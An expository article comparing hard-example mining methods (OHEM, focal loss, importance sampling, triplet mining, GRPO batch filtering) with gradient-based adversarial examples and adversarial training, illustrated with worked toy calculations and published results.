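# Hard-example mining and its relation to adversarial examples found by gradient descent

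## What are hard examples and adversarial examples?

Hard-example mining is a family of methods that train a machine-learning model mainly on the data it currently gets most wrong. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Researchers usually find such alterations by following the gradient of the model's error, which ordinary training also uses. Both procedures look for inputs on which a model does badly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) gave adversarial examples their name and described the search for them as "close in spirit" to hard-example mining. Mining selects inputs from existing data, while gradient search creates new ones, so it is an open question how much training on one kind helps with the other.

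Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and to studies from 2004 that defeated linear spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's team and a group led by Battista Biggio independently used gradient optimisation to construct such attacks.

### Classifiers, loss and margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The input is a list of numbers, called features. For a digital image, these are the brightness values of each pixel in each colour channel. In supervised learning, developers supply many inputs with their correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the loss small. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one labelled input. Unlike a count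 of errors, it distinguishes a confident correct answer from a narrowly correct one.

The logistic classifier is about the simplest case. It has two possible labels, +1 and −1. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A positive score means +1 and a negative score means −1. The margin is the correct label times the score, so a negative margin means that the classifier is wrong, and a large positive one means that the score would have to move a long way before the answer changed. The logistic loss, one of the standard choices that Cevher (2024) lists in lecture slides on the mathematics of data, depends on the margin alone:

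loss = ln(1 + exp(−margin))

The loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, at a margin of zero. It shrinks towards zero as the margin grows and rises almost linearly for badly misclassified inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the same model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and define the probability of label +1 as 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). The logistic loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

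An example with four features is small enough to work out by hand. The weights are w = (2, −1, 1, −2), there is no bias (no constant added to the score), and features can take any value. The results for four labelled points are below.

| Point | Features | Label | Score | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | +1 | 3 | 3 | 0.049 |
| B | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
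| C | (0, 1, 0, 0.5) | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

D is the only example the classifier gets wrong. Its score is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the classifier labels it −1 when the correct label is +1. B is A with every feature halved. The classifier still labels B correctly, but with half of A's margin and about four times its loss.

### Two gradients of one loss

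Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At each step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than a pass over the whole dataset.

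The loss also depends on the input, so it has a second gradient, with one entry per feature. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain that training minimises the loss over the weights with the data fixed, while an attack maximises the loss over a change to the input with the weights fixed. The computation is nearly the same, because backpropagation (the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network) continues back as far as the input, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch. Teaching slides from the Interactive Audio Lab describe the contrast geometrically, with gradient descent moving the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, and an attack moving the data point.

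For the logistic classifier both gradients are short formulas. Write y for the correct label and q for the probability that the model assigns to the wrong one:

gradient with respect to the weights = −y q x

gradient with respect to the input = −y q w

The weight gradient is a multiple of the data, and the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. At D, q is 0.622, so the weight gradient is (−0.311, −0.311, 0, −0.311) and the input gradient is (−1.245, 0.622, −0.622, 1.245). At A, the input gradient points in the same direction but is about 13 times shorter, because the model already gives the correct label a probability of 95%. The direction of the input gradient in this toy model depends only on the label, which makes the model convenient for studying attacks exactly. In a deep network, the direction generally changes from one input to the next.

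### Hard examples

A hard example is an input on which the current model has high loss. Among the four points, D is the hardest, followed by B, C and A.

The definition says "current" because how hard an example is depends on the model's weights, which change during training. Suppose training now takes one gradient step, of size 1, on D alone. The weights become (2.311, −0.689, 1, −1.689), and the loss on D falls from 0.974 to 0.710. The step also changes the loss on points it did not use. C shares two active features with D but has the opposite label, and its loss rises from 0.127 to 0.195. The loss on B falls from 0.201 to 0.175. B was harder than C before the step and is easier after it, although neither point changed.

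*Hard-Aware Deeply Cascaded Embedding* (2016) defines hard examples in the usual way, as those with large loss. It reports that losses are distributed differently in different models and keep shifting during training, which makes it difficult to fix a threshold for "hard" in advance.

Researchers who want a more stable ranking can use other measures. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) describes two: the probability that a model predicts an example correctly when that example was absent from its training data, and the point in training after which the model consistently gets the example right. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of such scores across training runs and network designs. The scores were noisy from one run to the next, but they correlated strongly with a single underlying notion of difficulty.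 Difficulty depended heavily on the network design for some examples and hardly at all for others. So hardness is partly a property of the data, and a ranking from a single model warrants some caution.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that whether an example is hard also depends on the rest of the training set. It graded the 1,281,167 training photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by training a ResNet-50 network to 50% training accuracy and recording which images it classified correctly. Another network, AlexNet, was then trained on one image at a time. It needed 40.76 steps on average to learn a "super hard" image and 43.12 to learn a "super easy" one, so the hard images were no harder to fit in isolation. They were presumably hard in normal training because training on the other images did not help the network learn them, or interfered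 with it.

High loss on an example doesn't show why the example is hard. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) separates examples that are hard because they are mislabelled, belong to a rare group, or are complex. A model may have the same loss on all three kinds, but only the mislabelled examples are bad to train on.

### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common formal definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for an original input x if the distance between them is at most some small number ε and the model misclassifies x′. The reasoning is that a change this small leaves the true class the same, so it should not change the model's answer. Many papers also require that the model classify the original correctly. Without that condition, point D would count as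 its own adversarial example, because the model misclassifies it without any alteration.

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and a norm measures its size. Three norms are the most common in the literature, and *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods that prove robustness, defines all three. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any feature, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.2), they are 0.2, about 0.245 and 0.4 respectively. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs whose perturbation from x has norm at most ε. With two features, it is a square for ℓ∞, a disc for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls ε the adversary's budget.

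Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, each value can change by at most eight of the original levels, so a mid-grey of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. All the values can change at once, however. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, and a perturbation that changes every one by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats norm and radius as part of the specification of robustness.

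The choice of norm also changes which adversarial examples an attack finds. In the image experiments in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), none of the adversarial examples from ℓ1 attacks lay inside the ℓ∞-ball under study, and none from ℓ∞ attacks lay inside the ℓ1-ball.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to pose the search. An attacker can fix ε and look for the perturbation in the ball that gives the highest loss, a problem known as the inner maximisation. Or the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The inner maximisation is closer to hard-example mining because it ranks candidates by loss. It always has a solution, but the solution may not be an adversarial example, because if the ball is small enough, the model may classify even the highest-loss point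 in it correctly.

Random changes do much less damage than changes found by searching. In an experiment on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, yet about half were still classified correctly.

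A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker may perturb each input within the ε-ball. The digit classifier in Inkawhich's tutorial has a clean accuracy of 98.7%. Under a one-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget, its accuracy falls to 90.6% at ε = 0.1 and 16.5% at ε = 0.3, where the perturbations are plainly visible but a person can still read the digits. The two accuracies under attack are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find mistakes that this one missed.

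Researchers use norms for convenience and generally don't treat them as a full account of what can go wrong. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. The author of a malicious program, for instance, can make large changes as long as the program still works. They defend the setting because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for robust models, similarly treats robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

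### Where hard inputs come from

Researchers can find inputs that a model gets wrong by selecting them from training data, constructing them with gradient search, or collecting them from the world. These methods differ in what guarantees that the labels are correct.

Hard-example mining selects real inputs that already have labels. But a good model has high loss on mislabeled inputs, so ranking by loss tends to put annotation errors at the top.

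No annotator labels a constructed input. It is given the label of the original, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. The copied label is reliable only if ε is small enough to preserve the true class. The constructed input may also be unlike anything that occurs naturally, as Zhao observes of many points in the ε-ball.

Hard real examples are unaltered inputs collected because models fail on them or because people expected them to be difficult. ImageNet-A, a well-known case, is a set of photographs that a standard network misclassified. A person needs to check the label of each input. These inputs can lie far outside any small ε-ball around a training image. For example, two photographs of the same object from different angles may differ by much more than 8/255 at almost every pixel.

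## How does hard-example mining work, and when does it backfire?

Hard-example mining grew out of object detection, where easy examples vastly outnumber useful ones. A typical face detector of the 1990s slid a small window across an image at several scales and classified each window as a face or not a face. Developers could use nearly every face photograph they found, but every window without a face was a negative example, so even a few images supplied more negatives than a training set could hold. Most of these negatives looked nothing like a face, and the classifier gained little from them.

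### Bootstrapping and hard negatives

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the standard solution, bootstrapping, to work by Sung and Poggio in the mid-1990s. Sung and Poggio first trained a detector on their face examples and a small set of non-faces. They ran it on random images, collected the non-face windows that it labelled as faces, added these to the training set as negatives and trained again. Their training set eventually held 47,316 windows, of which 4,150 were faces. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, trained a neural network in a similar way, adding its false detections to the training set as training went on, so they didn't have to choose by hand a set of examples that represented all non-faces.

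Bootstrapping in this form has no convergence proof, and developers usually ran only one round of it. Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved a much stronger result for support vector machines, or SVMs. A linear SVM is a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights and with the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

Unlike the logistic loss, the hinge loss is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. With the weights from the four-point example, A, B and C have margins of 3, 1.5 and 2, so their hinge loss is zero. D has a margin of −0.5 and a hinge loss of 1.5.

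The algorithm keeps a small working set of examples, the cache, and trains the SVM to find the optimal weights for it. It then searches the full dataset for hard examples, those with a margin below 1. If the cache already contains all of them, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it may drop cached examples with margins above 1, and it adds at least one missing hard example.

When the algorithm stops, the weights are optimal for the full dataset too. Every example outside the cache has zero loss, so these weights have the same total loss on the full dataset as on the cache. Any other weights have a higher loss on the cache, and the remaining examples can only add to it. The algorithm always stops, because the lowest achievable loss on the cache rises with each update and there are finitely many possible caches.

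This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose training problem is not convex and so may have many local minima. The usual losses also never reach zero. Under the logistic loss, a million copies of the easy point A would have a total loss of about 48,600, compared with 0.974 for D, so discarding the copies would change the function that training minimises.

### Online hard example mining

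Bootstrapping also became impractical with deep networks, because developers have to freeze the model while they search for new examples, and a deep detector needs hundreds of thousands of gradient steps. Shrivastava and colleagues introduced online hard example mining (OHEM), which shortens the freeze to a single step.

They built it into Fast R-CNN, a detector that takes an image and a list of candidate regions and assigns each region an object class or the label "background". A large convolutional network processes the whole image once. A smaller network then classifies each region using the shared output, so scoring extra regions costs relatively little. One training step with OHEM works as follows:

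1. Draw two images, which together have about 4,000 candidate regions, and run the large network on them.
2. Run the smaller network on every region and compute the loss, without computing any gradients.
3. Take the region with the highest loss and discard lower-loss regions that overlap it heavily. Repeat with the next highest. Two regions overlap heavily if their intersection covers more than 70% of their combined area.
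4. Keep the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss, backpropagate through those alone and update the weights.

Without the third step, near-copies of one difficult image patch could fill much of the batch. The fourth step replaces an average over all regions with an average over the worst few, which brings training closer to a min-max problem.

Standard Fast R-CNN relied on two hand-set rules. A quarter of each batch had to be objects, and background regions had to overlap an object by at least 10%, because such regions were thought to be the confusing ones. OHEM needs neither rule, because if a class is sampled too rarely, the loss on that class rises until its regions enter the batch.

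Shrivastava and colleagues compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds the objects in each class without false alarms, averaged over all classes.

| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, 128 regions per step | 59.6 | 67.2 |
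| Same, without the 10% overlap rule | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| 2,048 regions per step, no mining | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| OHEM, 128 regions per step | 62.0 | 69.9 |

OHEM gained 2.4 points with the smaller network and 2.7 with the larger one. With the larger network, simply training on many more regions (third row) gained 1.5 points, which suggests that part of OHEM's benefit came from considering more of the image. OHEM also lengthened each training step for the smaller network from 0.13 to 0.22 seconds.

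The benefit looks smaller in later detectors. On COCO, a larger and harder dataset, OHEM raised the average precision (AP) of Fast R-CNN from 19.7 to 22.6. For Fast R-CNN's successor, Faster R-CNN, with a more modern network, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) list a gain of only 0.2 AP, from 36.4 to 36.6, in *Is Heuristic Sampling Necessary in Training Deep Object Detectors?*

### Focal loss

OHEM gives each region a weight of one or zero, while focal loss keeps every example and smoothly reduces the weight of the easy ones. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for one-stage detectors, which skip the list of candidate regions and classify about 100,000 fixed boxes in every image. Background boxes can outnumber objects by about 1,000 to 1.

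Write p for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The focal loss is:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln(p)

The second factor, −ln(p), is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The first is a weight that falls to zero as the model becomes confident and correct. The exponent γ controls how quickly it falls, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has its loss divided by 100, while a misclassified example (p below 0.5) has its loss divided by at most 4.

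For the four toy points, 1 − p is the quantity q from the gradient formulas, the probability of the wrong label. With γ = 2, the losses change as follows:

| Point | q | Ordinary loss | Share of total | Focal loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.047 | 0.049 | 4% | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |
| B | 0.182 | 0.201 | 15% | 0.0067 | 2% |
| C | 0.119 | 0.127 | 9% | 0.0018 | 0.5% |
| D | 0.622 | 0.974 | 72% | 0.3774 | 98% |

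Focal loss matters most when there are many easy examples. Suppose an image has 100,000 background boxes that the model classifies correctly with p = 0.99, and 100 object boxes that it gets badly wrong (p = 0.1). Under the ordinary loss, the background boxes contribute about 1,005 and the objects about 230, so the background dominates even though the model has little left to learn from it. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the background contributes about 0.1 and the objects about 187.

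In experiments by Lin and colleagues on COCO, AP rose from 31.1 at γ = 0 to a peak of 34.0 at γ = 2, then fell to 32.2 at γ = 5, so too much emphasis on hard examples lowered AP. In a separate comparison with a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0 AP, while OHEM reached 32.8 with the best of nine settings and 24.0 with the worst. Lin and colleagues note that OHEM discards easy examples completely, whereas focal loss keeps a little of their influence.

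Chen and colleagues later challenged the explanation for these gains. Earlier experiments had put focal loss 4 to 7 AP ahead of ordinary cross-entropy on the same detector, but they argued that cross-entropy did badly because the huge number of background boxes made its gradient far too large at the start of training. They corrected this without favouring hard examples, by setting the detector's initial probability of an object to 0.00001, close to the true frequency, and multiplying the classification loss by 0.1. Cross-entropy then reached 36.3 AP, against 36.4 for focal loss.

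The correction was sensitive to how the loss was scaled. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 instead reduced AP to 26.8, and with no scaling at all training diverged. An automatic version of the method, which sets both values from the data and the other losses, reached 37.0 AP. In Faster R-CNN, it allowed training on every region with equal weight and raised AP from 36.8 to 38.4. So mining does not seem essential even in object detection, where it is best established. It is one of several ways to stop easy examples from dominating the gradient, and it may be one of the easier ones to set up.

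### Sampling by gradient norm

OHEM and focal loss change what training minimises. Importance sampling uses hardness only to choose which examples to train on, then corrects for the uneven sampling. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) contrasts it with curriculum learning, which presents easy examples first in the hope of a better final model. Importance sampling aims for the same average gradient as ordinary training, with less random noise.

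Suppose a dataset has N examples and training draws example i with probability p_i. (This p is a sampling probability, unlike the p in focal loss.) Each time example i comes up, the algorithm multiplies its gradient g_i by 1/(N p_i). An example drawn twice as often as under uniform sampling therefore counts half as much per draw. The average over many draws is:

Σ p_i × g_i / (N p_i) = (1/N) Σ g_i

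The sampling probabilities cancel, which leaves the gradient of the ordinary average loss. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every probability is above zero.

The choice of sampling probabilities does affect the variance, which measures how far a single random step tends to stray from the average. The variance is lowest when each example's probability is proportional to the length, or norm, of its gradient. This is because the variance equals the average squared length of the reweighted gradients minus the squared length of the true gradient, which is fixed. The average length of the reweighted gradients is also fixed, because the probabilities cancel there too, so the average squared length is smallest when all the lengths are equal. Sampling in proportion to gradient norm makes them equal, since each example's weight then exactly offsets the size of its gradient.

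At the toy points, the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights is q times the length of the input. The table compares four ways to choose the sampling probabilities, all with the correct reweighting.

| Sampling in proportion to | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.062 |
| Loss | 4% | 15% | 9% | 72% | 0.032 |
| q | 5% | 19% | 12% | 64% | 0.029 |
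| Gradient norm | 8% | 15% | 15% | 62% | 0.027 |

Gradient-norm sampling cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by 57%. Kutsuna expresses such gains as an effective minibatch size. Here, a minibatch sampled by gradient norm gives the same variance as a uniformly sampled one about 2.3 times as large.

Leaving out the weights would bias the estimate. Under gradient-norm sampling, the average gradient for the second weight would be −0.175 instead of the true −0.048, mostly because D would count far more than the other points. Training would then minimise a different function, as it does with OHEM.

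Computing the exact gradient norm of every example takes more work than the sampling saves. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) proposes using the loss instead, which takes less computation, on the grounds that ranking examples by loss reflects their ranking by gradient norm. The two rankings can differ. Among the toy points, B has a higher loss than C but a slightly smaller gradient, because its features are smaller. Sampling by loss still reduces the variance considerably in this case.

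Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, consider the loss a rather poor approximation of the gradient norm and use an upper bound on the norm instead. The bound depends mainly on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's final outputs, which takes only a forward pass to compute. For the logistic classifier, that part is q. Their algorithm draws a large batch uniformly, scores it with a forward pass, draws a smaller batch from it according to the scores, and updates the weights with the corrected gradients.

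Whether this saves time depends on the stage of training. Early on, all examples have gradients of similar size, so scoring them wastes time. Katharopoulos and Fleuret therefore start with uniform sampling and switch when the estimated benefit is large enough. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, scoring 640 examples to train on 128 takes as long as training on about 341 directly. To save time, the smaller batch must then be as useful as a uniformly sampled batch at least 2.67 times its size. They report test errors 5% to 17% lower, in relative terms, than uniform sampling gives in the same training time.

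### Mislabelled examples

All these methods treat high loss as a sign that an example is useful, but mislabelled examples tend to have high loss too. Suppose the toy classifier's data included a fifth point, E, with the same features as A but the wrong label, −1. Its margin would be −3 and its loss 3.049, about three times that of D. If OHEM kept only the hardest example, it would select E. One gradient step of size 1 on E changes the weights to about (1.05, −1, 0.05, −2). This raises the loss on three of the four correctly labelled points, from 0.049 to 0.289 on A, from 0.201 to 0.456 on B, and from 0.974 to 1.296 on D, which was the genuinely hard example. The loss on C stays the same because C shares no active features with E.

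Focal loss makes the problem worse, because E accounts for 69% of the ordinary loss over the five points but 88% of the focal loss with γ = 2. A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers, and Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. They designed it for class imbalance, and their experiments do not test how wrong labels affect it.

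Importance sampling with correct weights doesn't amplify the error in this way. Under gradient-norm sampling, E would be drawn 61% of the time, but the algorithm would multiply E's gradient by 0.33. On average, E would do as much harm as in ordinary training.

Mindermann and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2022, reducible-loss selection. They first train a second model on separate, held-out data. Each candidate example then gets a score:

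reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the held-out model

Training uses the candidates with the highest scores. An example that is easy for both models scores near zero. A mislabeled example also scores low, because both losses are high and largely cancel. A high score means the current model does badly on an example that a model can learn to predict from other data.

Suppose, for the toy points, that the held-out model has weights (3, 0, 1, −2). The scores are as follows:

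| Point | Current loss | Held-out loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.201 | 0.127 | 0.074 |
| C | 0.127 | 0.313 | −0.186 |
| D | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| E (wrong label) | 3.049 | 4.018 | −0.970 |

D moves to the top and E to the bottom, although E has by far the highest current loss. The method depends on the model trained on the held-out data. If those data contain the same systematic labelling mistakes, that model may learn them, and the mislabelled examples will look learnable. If the data contain few members of a rare group, the model's loss on that group may stay high, and the method may skip examples the main model needs.

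### Collapse in metric learning

Wrong labels are one reason to avoid the hardest examples, and another arises in metric learning. There, a network maps each input to a point in space, called its embedding, so that similar inputs end up close together. For instance, a face-recognition system should place two photographs of the same person closer to each other than to a photograph of anyone else.

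Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes the triplet losses that developers often use for this. A triplet consists of an anchor, a positive that matches it and a negative that doesn't. If d₊ is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive and d₋ the squared distance to the negative, a common version is:

triplet loss = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + α)

The constant α is the required gap between the two distances and plays a similar role to the 1 in the hinge loss. Most randomly chosen negatives are already far enough away to give zero loss, so training on them achieves nothing. Mining selects negatives that still produce a loss, but the hardest ones can push training towards a useless embedding in which every input maps to the same point. All distances are then zero, and every triplet has a loss of exactly α.

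With α = 0.2 and d₊ = 0.6, a very hard negative at d₋ = 0.1 is closer to the anchor than the positive is, and the loss is 0.7. If the network halves every squared distance, the loss drops to 0.45, and if all the embeddings collapse to a single point, it drops to 0.2. The network can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the whole space, without separating the negative from the positive.

FaceNet, a face-recognition system that Google researchers published in 2015, avoids this with semi-hard negatives. These are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than α:

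d₊ < d₋ < d₊ + α

In the example, a negative with d₋ = 0.7 meets this condition and has a loss of 0.1. Halving every distance would raise the loss to 0.15, and a collapse would raise it to 0.2. Shrinking all the distances raises the loss for every semi-hard negative, because that loss starts below α, so training has to increase the gap between the two distances. FaceNet also warned that mislabelled and poor-quality photographs would dominate a search for the hardest examples.

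Harder negatives don't always cause a collapse. Faghri trained networks to match images with captions, using the negative with the highest loss in each mini-batch. This improved both training speed and test results with no extra computation. Faghri also calls these negatives "semi-hard", but this definition, unlike FaceNet's, allows a negative to be closer than the positive. The method may work partly because it searches only within a batch. A random batch of 128 from a dataset of 100,000 has only about one chance in 780 of containing any particular example, so the most extreme negatives and the worst labelling errors seldom come up.

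### Problems that are too hard for reinforcement learning

Developers face a similar choice of problems when they train language models on mathematics or programming with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Nobody supplies the correct reasoning, so a problem's usefulness depends on the attempts the model produces.

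Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares the attempts at one problem with each other. In its standard form, each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The gradient is the average over attempts of each attempt's advantage times the gradient of that attempt's log-probability, ignoring refinements that limit the size of each update. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

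Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The reward then contributes no gradient, even if the attempts were long or a failed attempt came close to the correct answer.

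In supervised learning, a logistic classifier's gradient is largest on the examples that it gets most confidently wrong, because the label gives the right answer. The reverse happens with a pass-or-fail reward, because the model gets no information about the right answer until at least one attempt finds it.

Very hard problems are therefore a poor use of computation. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including a success. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is about 34% at a 5% success rate and over 99% at a 50% success rate. Problems that the model solves 95% of the time are as unproductive as those it solves 5% of the time.

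DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, addresses this with dynamic sampling. It draws more problems than it needs, discards those on which the attempts are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full, so every problem in the batch contributes to the gradient. The discarded attempts still use computation, and the filter has to run throughout training because a problem the model can't solve at one stage may become solvable later.

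## Is searching for adversarial examples a kind of hard-example mining?

Two of the earliest papers on adversarial examples in deep networks described gradient search as a way to extend hard-example mining to newly created inputs.

Image-recognition models are commonly trained on randomly deformed copies of each image. These deformations come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has already learned. Szegedy and colleagues noted that searching for deformations the current model gets wrong adapts training to the model, as hard-negative mining does. They tested the idea by training a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay (a penalty on large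 weights) alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The gain appeared only when they also perturbed the output of each layer and trained the layers above on the result. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on perturbed images alone improves accuracy.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on altered images, using an objective that gives equal weight to the loss on each original digit and the loss on its FGSM version. The FGSM version moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and it is recomputed as the weights change. They called this "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs". As a control, they trained two more networks on digits with random noise, which tests that description.

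| Training images | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% |
| With random noise of +ε or −ε at each pixel | 86.2% |
| With uniform random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
| With FGSM perturbations | 17.9% |

Noise of ±ε changes each pixel by as much as FGSM does, and only the signs differ. Choosing the signs by gradient, which is the part that resembles mining, therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But the same one-step attack was used for both training and testing, so the error under a stronger attack may be higher than 17.9%. Adversarial training also reduced error on unaltered digits, from 1.14% for a network of the same size to an average of 0.782% over five runs.

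### One objective for both

Distributionally robust optimisation makes the comparison precise. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss on a single distribution, the training data. The robust version allows a set of distributions and looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the worst of them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write the problem in this form:

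minimise over the weights: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss]

Here P is a distribution of labelled inputs, E_P[loss] is the expected loss under P, and 𝒫 is the permitted set. With N training examples, an imagined adversary can change two things: the share q_i of the total weight that example i receives, and the perturbation δ_i added to its input. The inner maximum is then:

max over q and δ of Σ q_i × loss(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

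Ordinary training fixes every q_i at 1/N and every δ_i at zero. Mining lets q vary, and adversarial training lets δ vary. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) describes changes in likelihood and changes in outcome as the two natural ways to build a set of permitted distributions, which researchers had traditionally treated as separate mechanisms. Its framework combines the two, so the worst distribution can both reweight and move the data, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) also describes.

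The table shows the effect of each choice on the four toy points. Reweighting is limited here to putting at most half of the total weight on any one point, and movement to changing each feature by at most 0.1.

| Permitted changes | Worst expected loss | Share of that loss from D |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.338 | 72% |
| Reweighting | 0.588 | 83% |
| Movement | 0.509 | 68% |
| Both | 0.864 | 80% |

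Reweighting the points concentrates the loss on D, the hardest one. Moving them raises the loss on every point and slightly reduces D's share of the total. Adversarial training therefore mines for hard examples within each ε-ball but not across the dataset. It searches for the hardest version of every example, including the easy ones, and weights them all equally.

In this example, at least, adversarial training does not amplify a wrong label as focal loss does. Point E, the mislabelled copy of A, accounts for 69% of the ordinary loss over the five points and 88% of the focal loss, but 64% of the loss when all five points can move by 0.1 per feature.

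### Reweighting the data

Hard-example mining follows from the shared objective if the weights q_i must add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/k. Shifting weight from an easier example to a harder one always raises the expected loss, so the worst choice puts a weight of 1/k on each of the k hardest examples. The worst expected loss is therefore the average of the k largest losses.

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) study the average of the k largest losses as a training objective in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*. It equals the ordinary average when k = N and the single largest loss when k = 1. OHEM applies a similar rule within each batch, but also removes overlapping regions.

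Finding the top k seems to require sorting the whole dataset after every update. Fan and colleagues avoid this with an equivalent formula:

average of the k largest losses = min over λ ≥ 0 of [λ + (1/k) Σ max(0, loss_i − λ)]

An example counts as hard if its loss is above the threshold λ. Training draws one example at a time. If the example is hard, the algorithm updates the weights to reduce its loss and raises λ slightly. Otherwise, the example contributes no loss gradient and the algorithm lowers λ slightly. The sizes of the two adjustments to λ keep about k out of every N examples above it.

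The formula also gives a limit on how selective mining can be. Suppose labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs. Fan and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a large dataset, k must be at least 10% of N for the minimiser to be guaranteed to agree with that classifier, because with a smaller k the unavoidable errors can dominate the objective.

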